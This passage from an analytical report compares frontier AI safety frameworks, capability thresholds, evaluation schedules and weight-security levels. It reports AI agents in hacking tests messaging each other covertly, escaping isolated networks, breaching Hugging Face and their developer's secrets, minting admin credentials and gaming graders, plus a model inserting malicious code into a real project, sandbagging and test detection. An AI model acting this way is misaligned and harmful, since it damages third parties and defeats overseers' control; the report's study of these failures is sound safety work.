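The calculation also treats the speed-up as a single jump that everyone notices. But as METR observed in its May review, AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, so part of the gap may be gone before anyone declares that A has arrived. The pace could then keep rising. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If progress ran at twice the normal pace for four months and then at four times the normal pace, B would follow after five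 months instead of six.

Late detection leaves even less time to prepare. If Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold for research automation by July 15, as METR thought plausible, almost four months passed before the company's announcement. In the example with progress doubled, that delay would leave about two months before B arrives, so a nine-month safeguard started on the day of the announcement would be seven months late.

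For the other three capabilities the speed-up is close to 1, but the remaining terms can change. If cyber offence comes first, the gap before replication may be short because the two capabilities draw on overlapping skills, and securing the model's weights may take longer because the attackers are better. If replication comes first, any safeguard that has to be applied to the model itself must be ready before copies escape.

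### Which safeguards AI can speed up

AI can most easily speed up work on software safeguards. It can help write and test filters for a chatbot, find and patch flaws, run evaluations and monitor other AI agents inside a company. It might also do safety research. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) expresses the hope that automating such research could make a safety standard that people could never reach in time achievable with enough computing power.

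People still have to check the results. Clymer and colleagues advise developers not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust those systems. An AI system could write a thousand pages of safety analysis overnight, but a person would have to read those pages if the developer wasn't sure of the system's goals.

Other safeguards depend on construction, hiring or legislation. A developer that needs a more secure data centre has to build it, and a security team needs vetted staff. IFP wants the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, to have at least $84 million a year and cites an earlier proposal for a staff of 184. Congress would still have to approve the money and CAISI would have to find the staff, even though AI could draft the budget request in minutes. Even finished software can go unused because, as Forethought points out, people may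 not trust it or may find it hard to use.

Most safeguards mix the two kinds of work. Suppose six months of the nine-month safeguard is software and three months is hiring, and one must follow the other. If AI makes only the software work 1.5 times as fast, the total falls to seven months, rather than the six it would take if AI sped up everything, and the developer in the earlier example is a month late. Even with unlimited AI help on the software, the safeguard would still take at least three months. A developer that expects AI to speed up its work should therefore start the hiring, construction and legal work first, and leave the software that AI will soon write faster for later.

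### Can policy choose the order?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that governments and researchers have some influence over the order in which technologies arrive, even if they can't stop a profitable one. He called for "differential technological development": slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, quotes the argument at length and questions it.

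Bostrom thought it better for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence could shorten the dangerous period between the first self-replicating nanomachines and adequate defences against them, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. The same doubt applies to research automation today. Having it before severe bio uplift helps only if the extra research produces defences faster than it produces dangers.

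In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) say this approach requires someone to be able to foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. They found that both are sometimes possible.

Forethought proposes bringing defensive uses of AI forward. People could collect training data for them, write tests for developers to aim at, remove obstacles to their use and persuade companies to give them computing power. A single group can often do this, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may require wide agreement. The gain might be only a few weeks or months where companies already have a commercial reason to build the tool. But even a small gain could put a defence ahead of the danger it is meant for, as starting three months earlier does in the example with progress doubled.

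Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt consider several ways the effort could fail. Companies might have built the tool anyway, a new generation of models might make it obsolete, or the work might speed up AI in general. They reply that even a temporary gain can be valuable at a critical time, and that something like a negotiation tool would probably have very little effect on overall AI progress.

Attackers and defenders often need the same skill. A model that can find flaws for a browser's maker to fix can also find them for a criminal. Attackers may benefit more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that an attacker needs only one weakness, while many organisations struggle with basic security and may not adopt better tools in time. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that there are already more flaws than attackers have the capacity to exploit. AI can supply skilled labour, so if a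 shortage of it is what limits attackers, they could exploit more of these flaws.

The usual response is to control who gets the capability first. Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and fixed it before the affected version reached the public. Anthropic followed the same principle when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners for defensive work. But this mainly protects organisations that get access or install the resulting patches. Willison (2026) argues in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that unequal access to strong models is already making software harder to secure. The head start therefore has to reach many defenders and last long enough for them to use it.

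Choosing defences that are of little use in an attack also helps. No one learns to make a virus from a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA or detects an outbreak early. There are fewer such defences in cybersecurity, although tools that install known patches faster nearly qualify.

Changing the order in which the four capabilities arrive would be much harder. Forethought's note on international projects suggests that only a joint international project should train very large models meant to automate AI research, while companies remain free to build other kinds. The note acknowledges that outsiders might alter a permitted model to do what the rules prohibit. The capabilities are also hard to separate, because programming is central to both hacking and AI research and is one of the most valuable commercial uses of AI. Policymakers have a better chance of speeding up particular defences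 by a few months than of holding back one capability while related ones advance.

### From 24 orders to six cases

Four capabilities can arrive in 24 different orders, but a planner doesn't need a schedule for each. The orders fall into eight groups, according to whether each of the other three capabilities arrives before or after research automation. This distinction matters most because research automation speeds up the arrival of whichever capabilities are still to come.

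Two of the eight groups have replication before research automation and cyber offence after it. These are unlikely, because a model that can take over computers and keep control of them already has much of the skill that cyber offence requires. They are still possible, since a model might rent computers instead of hacking them. For planning, it is reasonable to assume that if replication arrives before research automation, cyber offence does too, which leaves six groups.

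| Arrived before research automation | Still to come | Orders covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bio uplift, cyber offence, replication | 6 |
| Bio uplift | Cyber offence, replication | 2 |
| Cyber offence | Bio uplift, replication | 2 |
| Bio uplift, cyber offence | Replication | 2 |
| Cyber offence, replication | Bio uplift | 4 |
| Bio uplift, cyber offence, replication | None | 8 |

The order within each cell matters less. If two capabilities would normally arrive six months apart, doubling the pace of progress leaves three months between them. Few safeguards can be built in three months, so the developer has to prepare for both at once. Among the capabilities that have already arrived, bio uplift has little effect on when the others arrive, and cyber offence and replication share many skills.

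These cases are for scheduling. To check whether a particular promise has the right trigger, a planner also has to ask which capability comes first, and needs only four cases for that check.

Developers' announcements suggest that the world is in the fourth row of the table, with only replication still to come. If bio uplift means the more severe level, which Anthropic judges its models have not reached, the third row fits better. A developer should therefore now plan for both replication and the more severe level of bio uplift to arrive sooner than it once expected.

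## Thresholds and evaluations that trigger safeguards

An if-then commitment needs a written threshold and a way to find out whether a model has reached it. If a developer has no threshold for the capability that arrives first, or its tests don't detect that capability, even a good safeguard won't start.

### What each framework covers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. The latest numbered version of OpenAI's framework is version 2, from April 2025.

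| Danger | Anthropic 3.4 | OpenAI 2 | Google DeepMind 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio uplift | Two levels: helping people with basic training make known weapons, and replacing the rare experts needed for new ones | High: helping novices make known weapons. Critical: helping experts make new ones, or making a weapon without human help | One critical level, for attackers with low to medium resources, and a lower warning level |
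| Cyber offence | None | High: automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: doing so against the hardest targets | One critical level |
| AI research automation | One level: replacing the company's researchers, or doubling the pace of progress | High: a capable assistant for every researcher. Critical: full automation | Two critical levels: a substantial speed-up, and replacing a whole research team |
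| Autonomous replication | None | Under study, with no binding threshold | No separate level |
| Models that undermine human control | Covered where models have access to sensitive work | Under study | A lower warning level, grouped with AI research |

The warning levels in Google DeepMind's column, called "tracked" levels, are new. They mark a risk of significant but not severe harm, while the critical levels mark a risk of severe harm. The company responds to a tracked level with a lighter version of the process it uses for critical levels. In the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher welcomes the earlier warning but points out that the two biology levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that the framework doesn't explain what those words mean in practice.

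In August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to rewrite its framework so that it would bring together safeguards for training and release and take better account of what future models can do. By early December it did not appear to have published the new version, although OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes its safeguards during research, internal use and release. When OpenAI wrote version 2, it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Astra reached Critical before that update, so OpenAI had to judge it under rules written sixteen months earlier, when the company had no comparable model.

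### Why some capabilities have no threshold

Anthropic gives no reason for leaving out cyber offence, but a footnote in its policy may help explain the omission. It defines catastrophic risks as the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", which fits Williams and Freund's suggestion that Anthropic now thinks cyberattacks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is lower, at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack on a country's power plants could meet OpenAI's definition without meeting Anthropic's.

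Replication was one of Anthropic's original triggers for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned it into a checkpoint, at which it would test a model further and prepare stronger protections sooner. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but had since decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not call for ASL-3 protections. The 2026 table does not include replication.

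OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger meets five criteria: there is a plausible path to harm, the company can measure the capability, the harm would be severe, people could not have caused it with the tools of 2021, and it would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI moved replication to its list of subjects for further study because it thought the threat models were not mature enough.

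The measurement criterion means that a capability OpenAI cannot test well gets no threshold, even though poor tests could also let that capability arrive unnoticed. The rule has some merit, since the company would have to decide by feel whether a model had crossed a threshold that nobody can measure. But a developer could use a rougher substitute, such as treating replication as possible once a model is good at hacking and can work unaided for long periods.

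OpenAI's framework defines replication to exclude cases where the model relies on a capability that OpenAI tracks elsewhere, such as hacking. A model that spreads by breaking into computers should meet the cyber threshold, and the experiments on self-copying agents suggest this is a likely route. A model that instead earned money and rented computers would meet no threshold. OpenAI's listed response to replication is to make it a tracked category, so the company might start writing a threshold only after a model could already replicate.

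Google DeepMind chose the areas where it judged severe or significant risks most likely to arise: biological and similar weapons, cyber offence, manipulation, and AI research combined with misalignment (a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend). The GovAI review presumes that the company combined AI research with misalignment because the threats and protections are similar. That makes sense, because a model that does much of a company's research has many chances to interfere with it.

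Google DeepMind's closest equivalent to a replication threshold is its warning level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it understands its surroundings and can get around basic oversight well enough that "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The reviewer calls the definition vague, says it isn't clear what tests the company would use, and thinks this may be the most important warning level to get right.

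### The thresholds for AI research automation

Anthropic meets its research threshold if models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if the company can "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities.

Anthropic sets several conditions for the doubling. Progress must be twice as fast as the company would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models developed without much help from AI. Automated research must plausibly be a large part of the cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

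Because progress compounds, doubling its rate far more than doubles the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together have the same effect as a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the rate, one year brings two normal years of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling the yearly gain to 18-fold would take only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

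If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which corresponds to the threefold speed-up calculated earlier. Anthropic also stresses that doubling its researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

The word "expect" lets the threshold take effect before the speed-up shows in test scores. Suppose the pace doubles on January 1 and the company needs six months of results to be confident of it. A threshold that depends on observation takes effect in July, after a year's worth of progress at the old pace. A threshold that includes expectation could take effect in January, or earlier if the company sees its next model taking over more of the research. In the earlier nine-month example, a developer whose progress doubled had to start building the next safeguard three months before the first capability arrived.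 A test for the full capability cannot give that much notice, so the developer needs either a forecast or a test with a lower pass mark.

A forecast is easy to dispute, and a company has commercial reasons to forecast less progress when reaching a threshold would be inconvenient. Outsiders could not check the forecast behind Anthropic's November announcement.

Under the July revision, Anthropic also would not count the threshold as met if AI did most of the research but overall progress stayed at its usual pace because computing power or something else slowed down. Anthropic excludes this case because the trend could simply continue. That is reasonable if the worry is runaway progress, but a model with that much influence over research could still sabotage it. Anthropic would have to rely on its separate threshold for misaligned systems to cover that risk.

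A model meets Google DeepMind's lower threshold for AI research once Google has used the model to accelerate AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". The framework gives no figure for "substantially". For its research thresholds, the company may use evidence of its own progress as well as tests. It reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than it does, whereas an attacker might work harder than its testers to get dangerous help from a model.

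OpenAI gives two indicators for its Critical level. One is an AI research agent that outperforms people. The other is a period of several months in which a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, takes one-fifth of the time it took in 2024. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before it met this second indicator. The High level comes much earlier, when a model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would.

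The same speed-up could therefore trigger safeguards at one company but not at another. The doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic is close to Anthropic's threshold. It might count as "substantial" at Google DeepMind, but it would fall far short of the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical level. Because the thresholds differ, an announcement that a company has reached its own, or the lack of one, is limited evidence of which company has automated more of its research.

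### From a test score to a decision

Developers can't directly test whether a model would let an amateur build a weapon or cripple a power network, so they test narrower abilities and judge what the results imply. OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Its biology tests cover the information a weapon-maker would need and the model's skill at using tools for tasks such as ordering materials online. The company can follow up with slower investigations, including expert assessments and laboratory studies.

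OpenAI tries to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model by testing a version that almost never refuses, with the most capable settings and the best available tools. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for more research. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice on safeguards, so a high score doesn't automatically trigger them.

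In October 2024, Anthropic stopped setting its tests in advance. It had found that fixed tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too soon, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. From then on, staff had to make the case that a model was far enough from the threshold, so weak evidence counted in favour of safeguards. This kind of precaution led to four of the seven announcements in the earlier table of arrivals.

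Precaution works less well when the threshold is unclear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post about version 2, noted that the High level for biology could mean helping one novice in ten thousand or helping all of them. The High level for cyber offence requires a model to automate attacks, yet a model could make human hackers far more effective before it automated anything. The post also called the Critical cyber level extremely high, but Astra reached it less than a year and a half later.

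### Where the tests fail

A test loses much of its value when models can pass it easily. A perfect score, such as Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, shows that a model is at least as good as the test requires, but not how much better it is. A developer whose test has become too easy can build a harder one, which takes time, or assume that the model has crossed the threshold. The second choice is safer but can lead to burdensome restrictions on a harmless model.

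A low score can mislead too, because someone else may later get more out of the same model. OpenAI acknowledges that any single round of testing gives a lower bound on what a model can do. According to the critical post, however, the tests are meant to establish an upper bound, which requires a safety margin for better tools and techniques. Anthropic once planned for a sixfold margin but dropped the figure in 2024, saying the science wasn't mature enough to support a precise number. Google DeepMind has kept a form of margin in its early alerts, which are meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

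Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and could then hide an ability or behave better than they otherwise would. OpenAI calls deliberate or habitual underperformance "sandbagging" and lists it for further study. It plans either to find ways of drawing out the model's full ability or to assume a cautious upper bound on that ability. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that it will keep meeting its standard for misaligned systems, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

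When a model can recognise tests, thresholds for replication and misalignment lose the most reliability. Biology tests usually measure whether a model can do something, and testers can keep trying new prompts until it does. But whether a model would evade its overseers depends on how it behaves when it detects no oversight, and good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence of that.

Fast progress can also make a testing schedule too slow. Until October 2024, Anthropic's schedule called in part for a comprehensive assessment every three months. The company found that teams spent their time running frequent tests instead of improving them, so it lengthened the interval to six months. It also required a new assessment whenever effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, grew fourfold.

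The fourfold rule makes testing more frequent when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit comes first. If it grows 81-fold a year, a fourfold increase takes less than four months and triggers testing before the six-month limit. At that faster rate, a developer that tested only every six months would see a ninefold increase between tests, as much as in a full year at the slower rate.

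Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater research or misalignment risks than those it has already analysed. The 30-day requirement helps with sudden jumps in risk, if someone notices them. Google DeepMind says it may test more often if progress speeds up, but it requires a full assessment only before a new model's first release outside the company. A schedule tied to release suits biological uplift much better than research automation, because research automation can matter months before a release.

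### When testing does the damage

To learn how dangerous a model could be in the wrong hands, testers remove its safeguards, give it tools and ask it to do something harmful. A biology test usually produces text, which the testers can keep private. In a hacking test, the testers give the model practice targets and software for attacking them, and a sufficiently skilled model can go beyond those targets. The testers don't know beforehand whether the model is that skilled, so strong safeguards added only after they see the results come too late to make the test safe.

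In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face. It was running ExploitGym to estimate the upper limit of several models' hacking ability, without the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products. The test computers had no direct internet access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that agents working on separate tasks found a way to leave messages for one another, got onto the internet and looked for answers. They targeted Hugging Face because they thought it might hold the solutions. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the intrusion, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

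The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials. In a separate test on July 19, a model from the same family as Astra created a new administrator credential for itself using material that earlier agents had left behind.

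The choice of tasks made matters worse. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks may have had no known solution. But the agents rarely gave up, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another came from those 198. Many agents already had the right answer but kept attacking Hugging Face for days, because they had read about the test online and wrongly believed that OpenAI's grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for similar ways of cheating.

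OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent exchanging messages and others reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the messages again, but they decided the evaluation could continue. After an outage in early July, the security team rebuilt the software the agents had been using, without understanding its role in their communication, and testing resumed. The agents were in contact again by July 8. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

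OpenAI had been treating models as High for cyber offence since February and had added safeguards to its products, but it ran the tests without the same protection. After later experiments, it concluded that its product safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. OpenAI needed a rule requiring safeguards during the test itself, whatever the score, more than it needed another threshold.

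The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem in the same month. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute gave seven models one hacking challenge, for a total of 122 runs, with internet access and without filters against cyber misuse. The institute counted 19 actions, across 10 runs, that agents took against real people or organisations without permission. According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

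In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. The project's developer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The institute then searched about 40,000 older test records for similar behaviour and began adding live monitoring and tighter network controls for future tests.

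The institute stressed that these conditions differed from commercial use. That difference matters for judging the product's risk, but it does little to ease concerns about testing, which deliberately uses such conditions. In October, the institute reported that when it replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person had not made attacks less frequent. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs more often stated that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

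Anthropic has also had four incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic reports that all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and that a search of other records found nothing similar or worse. Meta has also reported that a model hacked real systems during testing. A model that treats its environment as simulated has no reason to be careful with real targets, so a tester's mistake about the network can quickly cause security problems for other people.

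OpenAI later tested whether Astra would repeat the July behaviour by placing tempting but forbidden targets in a simulation of the systems surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the forbidden targets in 56% of runs. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had rejected one of its actions.

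This is encouraging, especially since OpenAI rates Astra as the stronger hacker. But OpenAI modelled the trap on an incident it had just studied, and had trained Astra to respect security restrictions. Astra might also have recognised the trap. The result is some evidence that training reduced this kind of behaviour, but it does not justify testing Astra without containment.

Replication is similarly hard to test because a model that succeeds at a fully realistic test has already escaped. Testers have to use isolated networks or test the steps separately, then guess whether the model could carry out the whole process outside the test. Research automation is easier to observe because the developer can see its own work speed up. The main danger is that the test is also the developer's ordinary work, so nobody sees a reason to stop it.

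### Which triggers work for each first arrival

Judging by their wording, the three frameworks work best if bio uplift arrives first.

| First arrival | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio uplift | Works | Works | Works, with an earlier warning |
| Cyber offence | No trigger for misuse | Works if the tests are contained | Works at release, less clearly inside the company |
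| AI research automation | Works, and can start on a forecast | Early level requires only security; Critical may come late | Works once progress has sped up |
| Autonomous replication | Indirect at best | Works only through other thresholds | Indirect at best |

All three companies have a biology threshold and can test for it without much danger. The main risk from amateurs begins when they can use the model, so a test shortly before release can still be early enough to apply a filter. That test may not leave time to build a filter, so Google DeepMind's alerts and warning level are useful.

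If cyber offence comes first, Anthropic has to rely on its own judgement, as it did when it restricted Mythos Preview. Its threshold for misaligned systems might cover a model that attacks on its own initiative inside the company, but not a customer who uses the model to attack others. Google DeepMind requires protections against cyber misuse only when it releases a model outside the company, because it thinks measures such as background checks are enough to deal with insiders. Background checks would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, and in a case like that Google DeepMind would depend on its vaguer stealth level.

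Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the safeguards required when a model can automate research depend on which dangerous capability arrives first. As *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out, cyber offence is the only category whose High level clearly requires safeguards against a misaligned model in large-scale internal use. The High level for research automation requires only security controls. A model that can work unaided for long periods might also require the misalignment safeguards, but the wording is unclear. If research automation had arrived first, OpenAI's staff could have relied heavily on a model that the company had no clear duty to guard against. Cyber offence came first, so the requirement was in place, though the July tests show that OpenAI hadn't extended enough protection to the tests themselves.

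Anthropic's forecast gives it the best chance of starting safeguards early if research automation comes first. Once it reaches the threshold, Anthropic has at least one firm obligation, to get an outside review if its public risk report leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. But an early trigger is less useful if it leads mainly to recommendations, and many of the strongest protections in Anthropic's table are recommendations for the whole industry that the company says it can't commit to following alone.

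A developer's response may also depend on whether a competitor reaches a threshold first. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the other company. Google DeepMind also considers whether a similar model with weaker safeguards is already public. Lowering a safeguard may be fair when it has become pointless, but the least careful company to reach a threshold can then weaken the safeguards required of others.

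A trigger based on general ability would depend less on which dangerous capability arrives first. After the July incident, OpenAI began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools in any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't have to decide first whether the model is dangerous at biology or hacking, and the monitoring is already running when tests of those capabilities begin.

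OpenAI has since proposed that companies agree on a series of capability limits for AI and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that the company would judge progress partly by how well a model predicts text. The proposal does not set an exact threshold. A general measure could miss a small model trained mainly for hacking, so developers would still need separate tests for each capability.

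## Protecting model weights from theft

Release limits apply only while a model runs on its developer's computers. They depend on the developer keeping its weights from being stolen.

### What a thief gets

Filters, account bans and usage logs are part of the service around a model, so someone who copies the weights to other machines can run the model without them. The copy is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but the thief can undo that with further training. Google DeepMind gives this as its reason for securing the weights of models that reach its misuse thresholds.

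Theft also spares the thief most of the cost of building a model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would need only chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the design of the network), which the thief might be able to work out from the weights. RAND's estimate of the running cost works out at less than $7 per million words. The developer cannot get the stolen copy back. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, whose weights had permanently leaked.

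The value of a stolen copy depends on what the model can do. A terrorist who wants a weapons adviser needs little more than the model's answers. Google DeepMind expects research speed-ups to come from models built into a company's way of working, so a stolen copy of a model that speeds up research would be less useful by itself. The thief would also need enough computing power to train new models, which a large state might have but a criminal gang probably wouldn't.

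### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to a military takeover. It then defined five security levels, each by the attackers it should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions of those attackers.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources for one operation | Typical measures |
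|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access controls, standard cloud security |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
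| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption while the model runs, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Insiders have far less money and expertise than a syndicate, but they already have access. RAND put both in one category because defending against them takes a similar investment.

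RAND did not estimate what each level would cost a developer, but it expected costs to rise steeply. Modern cloud services already provide much of SL1, and SL2 mostly means applying good practice everywhere. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who built a parallel scale for protecting research methods, think a company could probably reach the third level without changing its basic structure. Reaching the fourth or fifth would reshape daily work and might require government help.

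Published cost and time estimates are mainly for SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and says that the United States is years away from being able to protect AI systems from hostile states. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI companies, began work in March 2025 and aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) focuses on buildings, hardware and other items that a developer must plan years ahead.

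In 2024 RAND said that nobody could yet achieve SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that developers could now build SL5 facilities with proven technology. Its design is for running trained models, with fixed software, few connections and restricted physical access. Those limits might suit a national security agency, but not a research team that changes its software every day. The design still needs detailed engineering and a prototype.

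The upper levels are less certain than the table suggests. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The experts agreed much more about SL1 and SL2.

### Where developers stand in 2026

Developers publish little about their security, partly because the details would help attackers. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a member of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few starting on SL4. The speaker noted that companies do not disclose this. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a forum post, says the leading laboratories are at least several years away from even a reduced version of SL5.

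Anthropic gives the most detailed timetable. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), the company says it hopes and expects its current protections to keep out most attackers who try to steal weights, but cannot assure any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. It aims to complete a "strong majority" of its listed security improvements by July 1, 2027. In the October version, Anthropic considered it plausible that its models could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, months before that target date.

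In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks, a more extreme security measure, were feasible within one to two years, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolated systems soon. The prototypes largely left out the accompanying physical security.

OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published comparable timetables. Nevo complained that OpenAI's framework did not commit the company to concrete security measures, even for models that significantly raise the risk of biological terrorism. The July break-in by OpenAI's own agents is also a poor sign, although it doesn't show how well the company guards its weights.

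Some recent security failures at Anthropic took little skill to exploit. In March 2026, security researchers found nearly 3,000 of its unpublished files at public web addresses, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, describes how an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview in April, on the day its limited release began. The group used the model, and there is no report that it took the weights. But RAND warned that strong security in one place does not make up for a gap in another, such as a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine.

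### Which level each first arrival calls for

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use RAND's levels in their recommendations.

| First arrival | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Bio uplift, lower threshold | Precautions against opportunistic theft | SL2+ |
| Bio uplift, higher threshold | Roughly SL4 | No separate threshold |
| Cyber offence | No recommendation | SL2+ |
| AI research automation | Roughly SL4 | SL3 for a substantial speed-up, SL4 for full automation |
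| Autonomous replication | No recommendation | No separate threshold |

"SL2+" is Google DeepMind's own label for SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. These measures include background checks, a team that looks for insider risks, and practice attacks that imitate skilled hackers.

Both companies present these levels as recommendations for the whole industry, and Google DeepMind can accept a lower level if, for example, rivals don't protect similar models any better. At the research threshold, Anthropic itself plans only to finish ambitious security projects and monitor its internal work closely. Its May 2025 policy was stricter, requiring at least protection against state-level thieves for a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress.

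SL3 is a safer target than SL2 even for the lower biology threshold, because the person who steals a model need not be the one who uses it to make a weapon. Google DeepMind argues, plausibly, that the people a model would help most with biological weapons are unlikely to be able to steal it. But a skilled criminal group could steal the weights to sell them or post them online, and an amateur would then only have to download them. The extra measures in SL2+ close part of the gap between SL2 and SL3.

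If research automation comes first, SL4 may be too low. SL4 should stop most standard state operations, which RAND says the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 times a year. Those states mount only a handful of top-priority operations, but a model that could give its owner a lasting lead in AI would be an obvious target for one. Thiergart and colleagues therefore list protecting a laboratory close to fully automating its research as a main use for SL5.

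Anthropic would adjust the level of security to the strongest plausible thief who isn't bound by a credible safety agreement. If the leading AI powers joined such an agreement, their developers would not have to guard against theft by one another, and a lower level might be enough.

### How cyber offence weakens a fixed level

A model capable of cyber offence is more worth stealing, and once attackers can use such a model, theft becomes easier. By RAND's figures, an SL3-class attack takes ten skilled people several months, or five person-years if "several months" means six, while a standard state operation takes 100 person-years. AI that multiplied the attackers' labour by 20 would close that gap, but it would not give a gang a state's other advantages, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

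RAND called for four independent security layers at SL4 partly because it thought that only some attackers could draw on large stocks of unknown software flaws. Models that find such flaws, as Astra did in tests, could give smaller groups this advantage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues assume that the attackers in each of their categories are people with a given amount of money and time, so a developer has to recheck what each category can do as AI improves.

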